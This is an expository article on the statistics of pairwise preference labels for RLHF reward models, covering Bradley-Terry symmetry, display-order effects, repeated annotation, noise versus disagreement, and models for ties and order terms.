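# Symmetry assumptions and repeated annotation in pairwise preference data for reward modelling

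## What a preference label records and what symmetry assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human comparisons to adjust a language model so that people like its answers better. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. One reason to collect comparisons, according to Liu, Shi and Sun's survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is that people often find comparing responses much easier than writing an ideal answer.

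Developers then fit a reward model to the picks, usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a score for a response to a prompt. In later training, this score replaces the annotator's judgment. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In rejection sampling, which is simpler, developers generate several candidate responses and fine-tune on the ones that score best. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Any regular quirk in how people produced the labels can end up in the score that this later training optimises.

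Here, a comparison is one prompt with two responses to judge against each other, in either order. An annotation, or label, is one judgement of one comparison by one human or AI annotator. Anyone who builds a pairwise preference dataset makes two decisions, sometimes without noticing. The first is whether to assume that the probability of preferring A to B is one minus the probability of preferring B to A. The second is whether to pay for several labels on the same comparison or for more comparisons.

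### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning the results of pairwise contests into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference between the rewards matters: adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Training minimises, over all labels, the loss

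−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

When the reward gap is 1 in favour of A, the model predicts that annotators choose A 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 for a label for A and 1.31 for a label for B, so a surprising label pulls the two scores together more strongly than an expected one pushes them apart.

In the Bradley-Terry model, symmetry follows from the sigmoid function. Since σ(−z) = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)), the sum σ(z) + σ(−z) is always 1. This holds for any rewards, so no data can change it. Other models are symmetric too. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) explicitly assumes that any function g that turns a score difference into a probability satisfies g(x) + g(−x) = 1. Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses a normal distribution, also satisfies this.

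### Three meanings of "prefers A"

Symmetry, then, is the condition

P(A preferred to B) = 1 − P(B preferred to A).

Papers also call this condition antisymmetry or skew-symmetry, because swapping A and B changes the sign of the log-odds. P can stand for three different things, and the condition is trivial or false depending on which one is meant.

A preference label can be interpreted in three ways. The most direct is as a record of the display position the annotator clicked, first or second. It can also mean that the annotator chose response A, wherever A appeared. Getting from the click to the response requires a record of which response appeared where, and a dataset that keeps only a "chosen" and a "rejected" text (all that the loss needs) has discarded that record. The third interpretation concerns the share of a population that prefers A, which cannot be determined from a single click.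 In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) use this third interpretation. They define P as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers one response to the other, and they state symmetry as an assumption about that probability.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that the labels in MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, favor response B by 1.78 to 1. If "B" is only a position on the screen, this may be an order effect, a change in the probability of choosing a response that comes from showing it first or second. If better responses happened to appear in position B more often, the imbalance reflects their quality. The ratio alone can't distinguish these explanations, and Jha does not establish the cause.

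When an annotator must choose one response from an unordered pair, with no ties allowed, symmetry follows from the meaning of the label, because "A won" and "B lost" describe the same event. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that every example is therefore equivalent to its flipped copy with the label inverted. Unlike ordinary binary classification, the task has no positive or negative class, so the true-positive rate equals the true-negative rate by definition.

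Order is where this stops being bookkeeping. Suppose 100 annotators see A first and another 100 see B first.

| Display | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, B second | 70 | 30 |
| B first, A second | 50 | 50 |
| Both orders | 120 | 80 |

Each row necessarily sums to 1, but the two "first" cells sum to 1.20. Annotators choose A with probability 0.70 when A comes first, and B with probability 0.50 when B comes first. Without an order effect, these would sum to 1. The excess of 0.20 is the increase in A's probability of being chosen when it comes first (0.70) rather than second (0.50). Averaging over the two orders restores symmetry, with shares of 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B.

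Those averages depend on each order having had the same number of displays. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the balanced data would put the reward gap at 0.41, the log-odds of 0.60. Had A always stood first, the gap would have come out at 0.85, and had A always stood second, at zero. The responses are the same in all three cases, and so are the people. (One can also estimate the order effect as a term of its own, if the dataset kept the positions.)

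### Ties and models that read both responses

Ties break the condition differently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare chatbot responses written with and without access to their personal memories, on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Of the 821 judgements that passed quality checks, 148 (18%) were ties. With the study's ordinary prompt, annotators preferred the response with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. Under symmetry, the first figure would be 100% minus the second, or 58.1%. The 19.4-point gap is the share of ties. Dropping the ties restores symmetry (48.0% against 52.0%), and so does counting each tie as half a vote for each side, but both require deciding what "about the same" means.

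Symmetry can also be defined for labels that include ties. When the two responses trade places, "A" and "B" verdicts should switch and a tie should stay a tie. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, counts any AI verdict that breaks this rule as a swap error. For graded labels, the analogous rule is that "A much better" should be exactly as likely as "B much better" is after the responses swap roles. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proves that, in an ordered-logit model (a graded extension of Bradley-Terry), this rule forces the cut-points between grades to be symmetric around zero. It treats the restriction as optional, since symmetric cut-points require fewer parameters but free ones can capture human biases such as loss aversion and framing. However, such a bias can make the cut-points asymmetric only if the two responses play different roles, such as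 first and second on the screen. If a coin toss decides which response is called A, and nothing the annotator sees depends on the toss, then "A much better" before the swap and "B much better" after it are the same event under two names, so they must be equally likely.

Some models can also violate symmetry. A scalar reward model cannot, because it scores each response separately. A pairwise preference model reads both responses together and gives one output for each order, and the two outputs may not add up to 1 unless the architecture forces them to. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test on mathematical proofs, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B picked the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second.

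### Symmetry is not transitivity

Transitivity means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. It concerns three responses, while symmetry concerns two, and a set of preferences can satisfy one without the other.

Munos and colleagues give an example in which three types of people, in equal numbers, judge three responses. Type 1 always prefers y2 to y1, type 2 always prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 always prefers y3 to y2. On every other pair, each type is indifferent and answers at random. Averaged over the population, y2 beats y1, y1 beats y3, and y3 beats y2, each with probability 2/3. These averaged preferences form a cycle, although no single type's preferences do. They are also symmetric, because the less preferred response in each pair wins with probability 1/3.

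No scalar reward can reproduce this cycle, since y2 would have to score above y1, y1 above y3, and y3 above y2. When all three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the responses equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that in any model that depends only on score differences, the preference probabilities for two pairs among any three responses determine the third. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so if y2 beats y1 at 2 to 1 and y1 beats y3 at 2 to 1, then y2 must beat y3 at 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. In the cycle, y2 beats y3 only 33% of the time.

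So symmetry is a much weaker assumption than Bradley-Terry, and preference cycles are not evidence against it. Conversely, annotators can violate symmetry by strongly favouring whichever response comes first and still produce a perfectly transitive ranking once their labels are averaged over the two orders.

### One label per comparison

Collecting K labels on each of N comparisons takes a budget of N × K labels. K is usually 1. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes the typical dataset as one where each response is compared with only one other response, once. *ResponseRank* (2025) started from MultiPref, which has four labels per comparison, and kept one label per comparison at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

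Data with larger K exist but are scarce. Jha looked for public datasets with several individual labels per comparison and had to exclude PRISM, a large collection of human feedback, because each conversation in it has one participant. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four datasets, each with roughly 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons after preprocessing. Even a dataset described as repeatedly annotated may contain few repeated labels. In one of the data sources for *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), only a small subset of comparisons had more than one labeler.

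A reward model trained with one label per comparison (K = 1) can still estimate probabilities by pooling similar comparisons, but the labels alone can't be used to check how it pooled them. Suppose that in one dataset the population splits 60 to 40 in favour of the longer response on every comparison, while in another everyone prefers the longer response on 60% of comparisons and the shorter on the rest. With one label per comparison, the longer response wins 60% of the time in both datasets, and only some further feature of the text could distinguish them. With two labels from different people, annotators disagree on 48% of comparisons in the first dataset (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) and on none in the second.

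### Noise and disagreement

A split vote can reflect label noise or disagreement. Label noise occurs when a label differs from the answer that the annotator, or the population, would give on careful, repeated judgement. Disagreement occurs when annotators hold stable but different views, and it does not imply that anyone has made an error.

A 60 to 40 split could come from people who all waver, each choosing A 60% of the time. It could equally come from 60% who always choose A and 40% who always choose B. Collect one label from each of 1,000 different people and the two populations look identical. In symbols, if p is one person's own probability of choosing A and p̄ is the population average, the variance of a label splits as

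p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across people,

with noise in the first term and disagreement in the second. Only asking the same person again separates them: the waverers would repeat their answer 52% of the time, the others always. The Bradley-Terry formula is no help, because it fits both stories. Sun and colleagues derive it by letting each annotator answer deterministically from a personal bias, so that chance enters only through who happens to answer. They add that the same formula follows from fixed scores and randomness in the act of judging.

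People are rarely asked to judge the same comparison twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days to judge 75 comparisons again, and they chose the same response in 51 of them (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% where they had said "slightly better". If we ignore ties and assume that errors are independent and equally likely in every judgement, 68% self-agreement implies that each judgement differs from the person's own stable preference 20% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The sample is tiny, however, and if responses changed sides on the screen between sittings, some of the inconsistency is an order effect.

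The best evidence for disagreement comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a dataset with three to five annotators per comparison. Annotators diverged on which response was better in about 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, excluding cases with only ties or slight preferences. When the researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause, length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%. They conclude that most divergence reflects individual taste or ambiguous prompts, and that it is a mistake to treat divergence as simple noise.

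That is probably right, but the researchers inferred the causes from the texts, and their agreement with one another was moderate (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was just under 0.6). Reading a text cannot show whether the annotator would have given the same answer on another day. An annotator's preference about length, for example, may be stable or may change from day to day. At the 20% error rate above, two people with identical tastes would still contradict each other on 32% of comparisons. This cannot be subtracted from the MultiPref figure because the task and the counting rule differ, but it is large enough that it remains unclear how much of the disagreement reflects taste and how much is noise.

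If a 60 to 40 split is noise around one shared answer, enough votes will recover that answer, but if the split reflects real disagreement, more votes only measure it more precisely. In that case, replacing the votes with the majority's choice discards the preferences of 40% of the population. Liu and colleagues therefore see the central statistical problem as deciding whether the reward model should estimate an average over everyone, the preferences of a subgroup, or those of one person.

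## Checking human labels for order effects

An order effect can be mistaken for noise or disagreement. An annotator who favours whichever response they read first may contradict themselves when they judge the same pair again in the opposite order, and two annotators with the same preferences may disagree because they saw different orders. To tell these cases apart, a team has to plan to record the presentation order before it collects any labels, since it cannot recover the order afterwards.

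### The audit

The check has four steps:

1. Randomise which response comes first, at the moment of display and separately for each annotator.
2. Store the order with every label, along with the annotator's identity and the time.
3. Show a random sample of comparisons to the same annotators again, with the two responses swapped.
4. Show another random sample to the same annotators again, in the original order.

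Both sets of repeats need the same delay, long enough for people to forget their first answer, and the interface should hide that answer. The same annotator has to give both answers because tastes differ between people.

Several studies have used parts of this. *LLMAdBench* randomised left and right, and also shuffled the tasks so that the same advertised brand never came up twice in a row. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which people rated how similar two responses were, repeated some pairs after a substantial delay with the order reversed. It also included "catch" items in which the two responses were identical, to see whether raters were paying attention. In a preference study without ties, identical responses would have a second use: annotators have no difference in quality to go on, so a lean towards one side across many such items is an order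 effect. (Or an effect of the name, since the response on the left is usually also the one called A.)

### Why some repeats keep the same order

People sometimes change their answers even when the repeated comparison is identical. If a team ran only swapped repeats and found as many changed answers as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did after three days (32%), it might wrongly attribute all of the changes to order.

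Suppose a team runs 1,000 repeats of each kind, without ties, and gets these results:

| Repeat | Same response chosen | Different response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Same order | 880 | 120 (12%) |
| Swapped order | 830 | 170 (17%) |

Most of the 17% would have happened anyway, but the excess of 5 percentage points is evidence that position matters. With 1,000 repeats of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the excess is about 2 to 8 points. With 200 of each, it would be about −2 to 12 points, and the team could not rule out that order has no effect. The team needs about 770 repeats of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true excess of 5 points, and more if a few annotators supply most of the repeats.

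It is tempting to read the 5 points as the size of the order effect, but that would be wrong. Let a be the probability that an annotator chooses response A when it comes first, and b the probability when it comes second, so that the order effect is a − b. If the two judgements are independent and the same-order repeats are split evenly between the two orders, then

changes on same-order repeats = a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)

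changes on swapped repeats = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

excess = (a − b)².

The excess is the square of the order effect, averaged over comparisons and annotators. An annotator who chooses A 60% of the time when it is first and 40% when it is second has an order effect of 20 points. That annotator changes answer on 48% of same-order repeats and 52% of swapped ones, so the excess is only 4 points. In the example, the average size of the order effect, ignoring its direction, could be from 5 to 17 points. It is 5 if annotators choose entirely by position on one comparison in twenty and ignore position on the rest, and it approaches 17 if many comparisons each have a moderate effect.

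Only the swapped repeats can show which position annotators favour on average. An annotator who changes response after a swap has chosen the same position twice. Suppose that 1,000 swapped repeats produce 170 changes, 105 where the annotator chose the first position both times and 65 where they chose the second. Ordinary inconsistency adds equally to both groups, so the difference of 40 in 1,000 estimates an average order effect of 4 percentage points in favour of the first response. Same-order repeats aren't needed for that estimate, but they are needed when the effects run in both directions, for instance because some annotators favour the first response and others the second. The changes might then split 85 to 85, and the effect of position would be detectable only as a higher rate of change in swapped repeats than in same-order ones.

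Repeating a comparison with an AI judge is cheap, whether the responses stay in the same order or are swapped. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found that one model's choice of winner changed in 1.4% of identical replays and in 8.5% to 8.8% of swapped pairs.

Swapped repeats alone are still useful. The average size of the order effect cannot exceed the share of answers that change after a swap, so a low share means the average effect is small, whatever the level of ordinary inconsistency. A high share could come from an order effect, ordinary inconsistency or both, and swapped repeats alone cannot distinguish between them.

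### When one side wins more often

Many datasets have no repeats, so the only visible sign of an order effect is that one position wins more often. But this can also happen without any bias in the annotators. For example, a strong model's responses might beat a weak model's 60% of the time in either order. If the data pipeline puts the strong model's response second in three quarters of the comparisons, annotators will choose the second response 55% of the time (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4).

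If a coin toss decides the order of each display, the stronger response appears second half the time, so without an order effect the first response should win 50% of the time. Any deviation beyond chance is due to order. The average order effect is twice the distance from 50%. If the first response wins 52% of the time, a response is on average 4 percentage points more likely to win when shown first than when shown second.

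The best-known imbalance in human preference data comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which added direct preference judgements to the HelpSteer2 ratings. Annotators judged each comparison on a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. After averaging, Response 2 won 41.6% of comparisons, Response 1 won 36.5%, and the rest came out as no preference. The published counts imply about 9,100 comparisons. With that many, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 2 percentage points, and the gap here is 5.1.

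Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have supplied Response 2 more often, or that the response annotators read later may have made a stronger impression (recency bias). For the first explanation to account for the whole gap, the stronger response would need to have been Response 2 in only about two thirds of the decided comparisons, if it won 60% of them. If order explains the whole gap instead, being read second raised a response's win rate among decided comparisons by about 6.5 percentage points.

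The separate helpfulness ratings also favour Response 2, which scored higher in 39.3% of comparisons, while Response 1 scored higher in 33.9%. A real difference in quality would produce this gap, but recency could also have raised Response 2's ratings, because the annotators gave them in the same task, with both responses available.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, reports a more lopsided pattern, with individual annotators choosing option A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. They could all have favoured A because the better items happened to be in that position more often. If everyone judged the same pairs in the same positions, this placement cannot explain the 17-point spread between annotators, but differences in taste and in how often they chose ties (from 0% to 25.7% of answers) might.

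### Human judgements with the order swapped

Two earlier studies showed people the same comparison in both orders. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 30 language models in ten Indian languages, with three annotators for each comparison and a tie option. Each model's responses appeared equally often as A and as B. The researchers also duplicated 10% of the comparisons (roughly 2,000) with the options flipped. The verdict stayed the same in over 90% of these on average, and they concluded that position bias was very low.

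That conclusion holds for the verdicts even without same-order repeats, because of the bound above. It may not hold for single labels, because the study's standard verdict is the majority vote of three annotators, which can hide changes in individual votes. If each annotator independently picks A 90% of the time, one person's answers will differ between two sittings 18% of the time, but the majority's will differ only about 5% of the time. The study also paired every model with every other in each language, from GPT-4o down to small models that scored badly in all ten. Many of those comparisons must have been easy, and position can have little effect on an easy comparison.

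Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, looked at individual workers instead. They recruited 75 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned three to each of 25 instructions. Each worker judged 15 pairs of responses in both orders, which makes 750 displays and 2,250 judgements in total. Workers were told on screen to open System A's answer before System B's.

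The researchers showed workers the same pair of responses in both orders and counted how often a worker chose the response shown first both times, and how often the one shown second both times. They report the larger of the two averages, 0.20. A worker choosing at random would score about 0.25 on each.

This number is hard to interpret. If the smaller average was close to zero, workers changed their answer after about 20% of swaps, nearly always in favour of one position, and the order effect was about 20 points. If the smaller average was also close to 0.20, they changed it after about 40% of swaps and the average order effect was near zero, so the workers were mostly inconsistent. The random baseline cannot distinguish these cases, since random clicking scores worse than the workers did but involves no order effect. Each worker also saw both orders within a single batch of 30, so some may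 have remembered their earlier answer and looked more consistent than they were.

The two results do not necessarily conflict, because one concerns verdicts that probably combine three people's judgments, often on lopsided comparisons, and the other concerns individual crowd workers.

### Human data from 2026

Both studies used responses from models that are now old. The most useful newer evidence is in *LLMAdBench*, which randomised the order and collected 18,576 human judgements by asking six questions about each of 1,548 comparisons, once with the advertisement labelled as sponsored and once without. Leaving out ties, annotators chose the left-hand response 50.8% of the time in the labelled condition and 50.9% in the unlabelled one. Because the order was random, these figures imply an average order effect of a little under 2 points. However, the six answers about a comparison are not independent,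 and if each comparison counts as a single observation, the margin of error on this effect is about 5 points either way.

The study also estimated how much being on the left helped a response in overall preference, accounting for the position of the advertisements. The two estimates correspond to about 3 points for evenly matched responses, and the study marks neither as distinguishable from zero.

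That makes a large average effect unlikely among these annotators, who were students and researchers and had to pass attention checks. It is weaker evidence against individual biases that cancel out in the average. The share of left-hand choices varied between annotators with a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points, but the median annotator judged only about 49 comparisons, and chance alone would produce a spread of roughly 3 to 7 points, depending on how strongly the six answers are correlated. Swapped and same-order repeats would have shown whether some people favoured the left and others the right. The paper reports 12 annotators in its description of recruitment, but 32 and 30 in its table of annotator profiles.

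Order may matter more for speech, because a listener has to hear one clip before the other. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared preferences for text and audio, participants went back to the first clip after hearing the second in 214 of 920 audio trials. The study recommends continuous ratings for audio, partly on the grounds that a binary choice can't be adjusted for order afterwards. Although this is true of a single label, a team can correct the average across many labels if it randomised and recorded the order.

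There still seem to be no human preference data with both same-order and swapped repeats. Existing datasets are unlikely to fill this gap because, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out, the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the widely used ones. The paper also reports some accidental repeats in PRISM, where one annotator gave the same response scores of 87 and 54. An annotator without a stable view can produce a difference like that even if order has no effect.

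### Close comparisons

We also don't know whether order effects grow when two responses are close in quality. We would expect them to, because an annotator with little else to go on might choose by position. In HelpSteer2-Preference, "slightly better" verdicts account for most of the imbalance. Annotators slightly preferred Response 2 in 18.5% of all comparisons and Response 1 in 14.8%. Response 2 won 56% of the slight preferences and 52% of the stronger ones. But we would also expect this pattern if Response 2 tended to come from a slightly stronger model, since most of that model's wins would be by small margins.

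Part of the growth would appear even if the order effect were constant in log-odds. Suppose that coming first rather than second always adds 0.2 to the log-odds of being chosen. For evenly matched responses, this raises the probability from 47.5% to 52.5%, a change of 5 percentage points. For a response that wins 88% of the time on average, it raises the probability from 87.0% to 89.1%, a change of 2.1 points. None of these studies shows whether the effect on the log-odds also grows as the responses get closer.

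*LLMAdBench* offers a little evidence that order effects don't increase dramatically when responses are similar. Its paired responses were nearly identical apart from the position of the advertisement, and the average order effect was still small. But the position of an advertisement is easy to notice, and people may have firm views about it. Two long answers of similar quality could be harder to tell apart.

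An audit could settle this by repeating comparisons in both the same order and the swapped order, at several levels of closeness between the responses. The same-order repeats matter most for close comparisons, where ordinary inconsistency is probably highest, judging by the "slightly better" choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. With swapped repeats alone, the share of changed answers would rise as responses got closer even if position had no influence. The team should also judge closeness from other annotators' labels, because an annotator's own first answer already includes any order effect being measured.

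## Estimating order effects and ties, and their effect on fitted rewards

A team that stored the display order with each label can estimate the order effect while it fits the rewards, and so keep the two apart. The Bradley-Terry model needs one more number for this. Let d be the reward difference r(A) − r(B), and let o be the order term. Then

P(A chosen when it comes first) = σ(d + o)

P(A chosen when it comes second) = σ(d − o).

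A positive o means that annotators lean towards the first response, and a negative o towards the second. Davidson and Beaver proposed this extension in 1977, and sports statisticians use the same formula for home advantage. If two responses are evenly matched, an o of 0.1 makes each about 5 percentage points more likely to win when shown first than when shown second, and an o of 0.5 makes it 24 points more likely.

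In the earlier example, annotators chose A 70% of the time when it came first and 50% when it came second. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0, so d is their average, 0.42, and o is half the gap between them, also 0.42.

In reward model training, the order effect o is a single extra parameter. The loss for a label becomes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + o) if the chosen response came first, and +o changes to −o if it came second. After training, the team discards o and keeps the rewards. Standard software has long included this option for ordinary paired comparisons. For example, *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes an R package that can fit an order or "home advantage" effect.

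### Which data reveal the order term

The simplest evidence is a comparison that annotators judged in both orders, since o is then half the difference between the two log-odds. But no comparison has to appear in both orders. Suppose A comes first against B, B first against C, and C first against A. The log-odds that the first response wins are

r(A) − r(B) + o, r(B) − r(C) + o, r(C) − r(A) + o.

The rewards cancel in the sum, which leaves 3o. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *DIAL* that, if comparisons link all the items, the data determine o if and only if the order terms around some closed loop of comparisons don't cancel. Any loop of three comparisons meets this condition, whatever the orders, because three terms of +o or −o cannot sum to zero.

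Order terms can cancel around a loop of four comparisons, and one common design guarantees that they do. If a team always shows the new model's response first and the old model's second, every loop alternates between the two groups of responses. A preference model with an order term of 0.5 then makes the same predictions as one with no order term and an extra 0.5 on the reward of every response from the new model, so collecting more labels with this design can't distinguish the two.

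Reward modelling data usually contain no loops, because each response appears in only one comparison. If every response had its own free score, only comparisons shown in both orders could reveal o. But a reward model computes its scores from the text, so different comparisons share parameters, and o acts like the intercept in a logistic regression on the differences between the first text and the second. It can be separated from the rewards as long as nothing in the texts predicts which one came first. Randomizing the order ensures this on average. Without randomization, a model with billions of parameters may use some feature of the text that predicts position, which makes the estimate of o unreliable.

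### What happens when the fit ignores order

If d = 1 and o = 0.5, annotators choose A 81.8% of the time when it comes first and 62.2% when it comes second. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit uses only A's overall win rate, which depends on how often A came first.

| Display | A's win rate | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 81.8% | 1.50 |
| A first three times in four | 76.9% | 1.20 |
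| Each order equally often | 72.0% | 0.945 |
| A always second | 62.2% | 0.50 |

Even with balanced order, the fitted difference is slightly smaller than the true difference of 1. The log-odds for the two orders, 1.5 and 0.5, average to exactly 1, but pooling the data averages the win probabilities instead. Because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends, moving from 1 to 1.5 raises A's win rate less than moving from 1 to 0.5 lowers it.

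Balancing the order still preserves the ranking. Cai and colleagues show that, for any finite o, the averaged probability is above one half exactly when d is positive. This also holds when annotators have different order terms, because it holds for each annotator's average.

The shrinkage is proportionally greatest for close comparisons. When d is near zero, the fitted difference is about 4σ(o)(1 − σ(o)) times the true one, which is 0.94 for o = 0.5 and 0.42 for o = 2. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, balanced data with o = 2 would imply gaps of 0.45 between A and B, 0.45 between B and C, and 1.05 between A and C. No set of three rewards fits all of these, so strong order effects can make Bradley-Terry look wrong even where it describes people's preferences perfectly. With o = 0.5, the mismatch is tiny (0.94, 0.94 and 1.91).

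A uniform shrinkage of 5.5% would hardly matter in later training. It is equivalent to making the penalty for drifting from the starting model about 6% stronger, and developers tune that penalty anyway. But the order effect might be stronger for some kinds of prompt, such as those with long answers that are tiring to compare. The rewards for those prompts would then shrink more, and reinforcement learning would put less weight on them than annotators' preferences justify.

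### How position becomes a learned preference

A scalar reward model does not take a response's position as input. If position is unrelated to the text, the only systematic error the order effect causes is the shrinkage. But if position is correlated with the source, length or style of the responses, the model can fit the extra wins from position as an effect of that feature.

Suppose that two sources, X and Y, write equally good responses, that X tends to use bulleted lists, and that X's response comes first in three quarters of the comparisons. With o = 0.5, X wins 56% of the time. The reward model learns a bonus of about 0.25 for bulleted lists, or 0.5 if X always comes first. Reinforcement learning would then train the language model to use more lists, although the annotators in this example don't care about them. The order effect can also reverse the ranking. If X's responses are worse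 by 0.3 and always come first, their fitted reward is 0.2 higher than that of Y's responses.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, if stronger models supplied the second response more often and annotators also favoured that position, the reward model would overstate how much better the stronger models are.

An order term fixes this if the order varied. In the example, X wins 62% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second, which gives d = 0 and o = 0.5. If X had always come first, the order term and the bonus for lists would be interchangeable, as with the new and old models above. Swapping the two texts in the training file and inverting the label does not help, because the Bradley-Terry loss contains only r(chosen) − r(rejected), so the swapped copy repeats the same term.

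### Separating AI judges' order effects from human preferences

*DIAL* uses the order term to combine many AI judgements with a few human ones. Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgements from 21 AI judges, in both display orders, on three public datasets with human labels. They score whole language models (20 in Chatbot Arena, the largest dataset) rather than single responses, so the data contain many loops.

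The method first fits separate scores and an order term for each AI judge. It then extracts the judges' common scores, without the order effects, and uses the human comparisons to estimate how closely human preferences follow them. The simplest version estimates a single number for this. An adaptive version also uses the human labels to revise the common scores, which helps when AI judgements are scarce or misleading.

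To test the effect of unbalanced order, the researchers took the five judges that changed their verdicts most often after a swap. They kept all the judgements in one order and only 5% of the swapped copies. A fit that pooled the judges and ignored order became much worse at predicting held-out human labels, while the fits with order terms stayed stable. The mechanism is the same as with the bulleted lists. The order depended on which two models were being compared, so the pooled fit gave some models higher scores because of their position.

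The model assumes that each judge has the same order term in every comparison, which is unlikely to be exactly true. In a simulation, the researchers let the term vary between pairs of items, with a standard deviation of up to 1, but still fitted one term per judge. The rank correlation between the adaptive version's scores and the true human scores (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement) fell from 0.97 to 0.93. Using the human labels alone gave 0.89. A constant order term can therefore be a useful approximation even when the true effect varies a lot, at least when the rest of the model is correct, as it was here.

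Correcting for order effects does not make an AI judge's preferences match human ones. For non-English prompts in Chatbot Arena, a statistical test was possible on 48 splits of the data, and in all of them it rejected the assumption that human scores follow the judges' common scores. When the researchers refitted the common scores to those prompts, the test no longer rejected the assumption in any split.

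*DIAL* has no order term for the human labels, so any human order effect remains in the final scores. If display order were balanced, the effect would only shrink the scores, but PandaLM, one of the three datasets, always used one display order for its original comparisons.

### What a tie means

When annotators may declare a tie, P(A) + P(B) = 1 − P(tie), so a model needs a rule for the third outcome. Davidson's 1970 model gives each outcome a weight and divides by the sum of the three:

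- A wins: e^r(A)
- B wins: e^r(B)
- tie: ν e^((r(A) + r(B))/2)

The parameter ν ≥ 0 sets how common ties are. Evenly matched responses tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), and ties become rarer as the difference between their rewards grows. With ν = 0.5, the tie rate is 20% for equal rewards, 18% for a difference of 1 and 10% for a difference of 3. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) extended the model to comparisons of more than two items, which suits annotation tasks where people rank several responses at once.

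Instead of modelling ties, many teams drop them or count a tie as half a win for each side. *Extended Bradley-Terry models* (2010), a set of slides on statistical software, calls the half-win rule "crude". Whether it is worse than dropping ties depends on how the ties arise.

In Davidson's model, the odds of A winning rather than B are e^d, where d is the reward difference, with or without ties. Dropping ties therefore gives the right reward difference, while counting each tie as half a win for each response shrinks it. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, the annotator forms a noisy impression of the difference and declares a tie if that impression is within c of zero, so P(A) = σ(d − c) and P(B) = σ(−d − c). The table shows the result for a true difference of 1 when evenly matched responses tie 20% of the time.

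| How ties arise | Fit after dropping ties | Fit with ties as half |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Rao and Kupper | 1.19 | 0.96 |

If annotators behave as Rao and Kupper assume, the crude rule is nearly right and dropping ties exaggerates the difference.

Dropping ties assumes that the annotators who tied would have split in the same proportion as everyone else if they had been forced to choose. Counting each tie as half a win for each response assumes that they would have split evenly. A team can check either assumption by asking a sample of these annotators to choose anyway.

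The two shortcuts differ most when ties dominate. Suppose that 90 of 100 annotators declare a tie, nine choose A and one chooses B. Dropping the ties gives a fitted difference of 2.2, the same as if A had won 90 to 10. Counting each tie as half a win for each response gives 0.16. If ties are much less common in the rest of the dataset, so that ν is fixed at 0.5, Davidson's model gives 0.20. Data like these would be very unlikely under that model, but the ties still count as evidence that the responses are close. Dropping them discards that evidence.

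### A fit with ties and order together

*LLMAdBench* combines Davidson's tie model with the order term. It assigns a score to each of four positions of the advertisement within the response (front, early, late and end). The model multiplies the weight of whichever response came first by e^o, and the weight of a tie by e^(o/2). A tie is then most likely when the second response scores o higher than the first, which cancels the first one's advantage. An order effect can therefore show up in the ties as well as the wins.

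For overall preference, the small human order effect described earlier gives an order term of 0.070 when the advertisement is labelled as sponsored and 0.056 when it is not. Both are small compared with the differences under study. Without the label, people preferred the late position to the end position by 0.23 in log-odds, about four times the order term. With balanced order, an order term of 0.07 would shrink the reward differences by about 0.1%.

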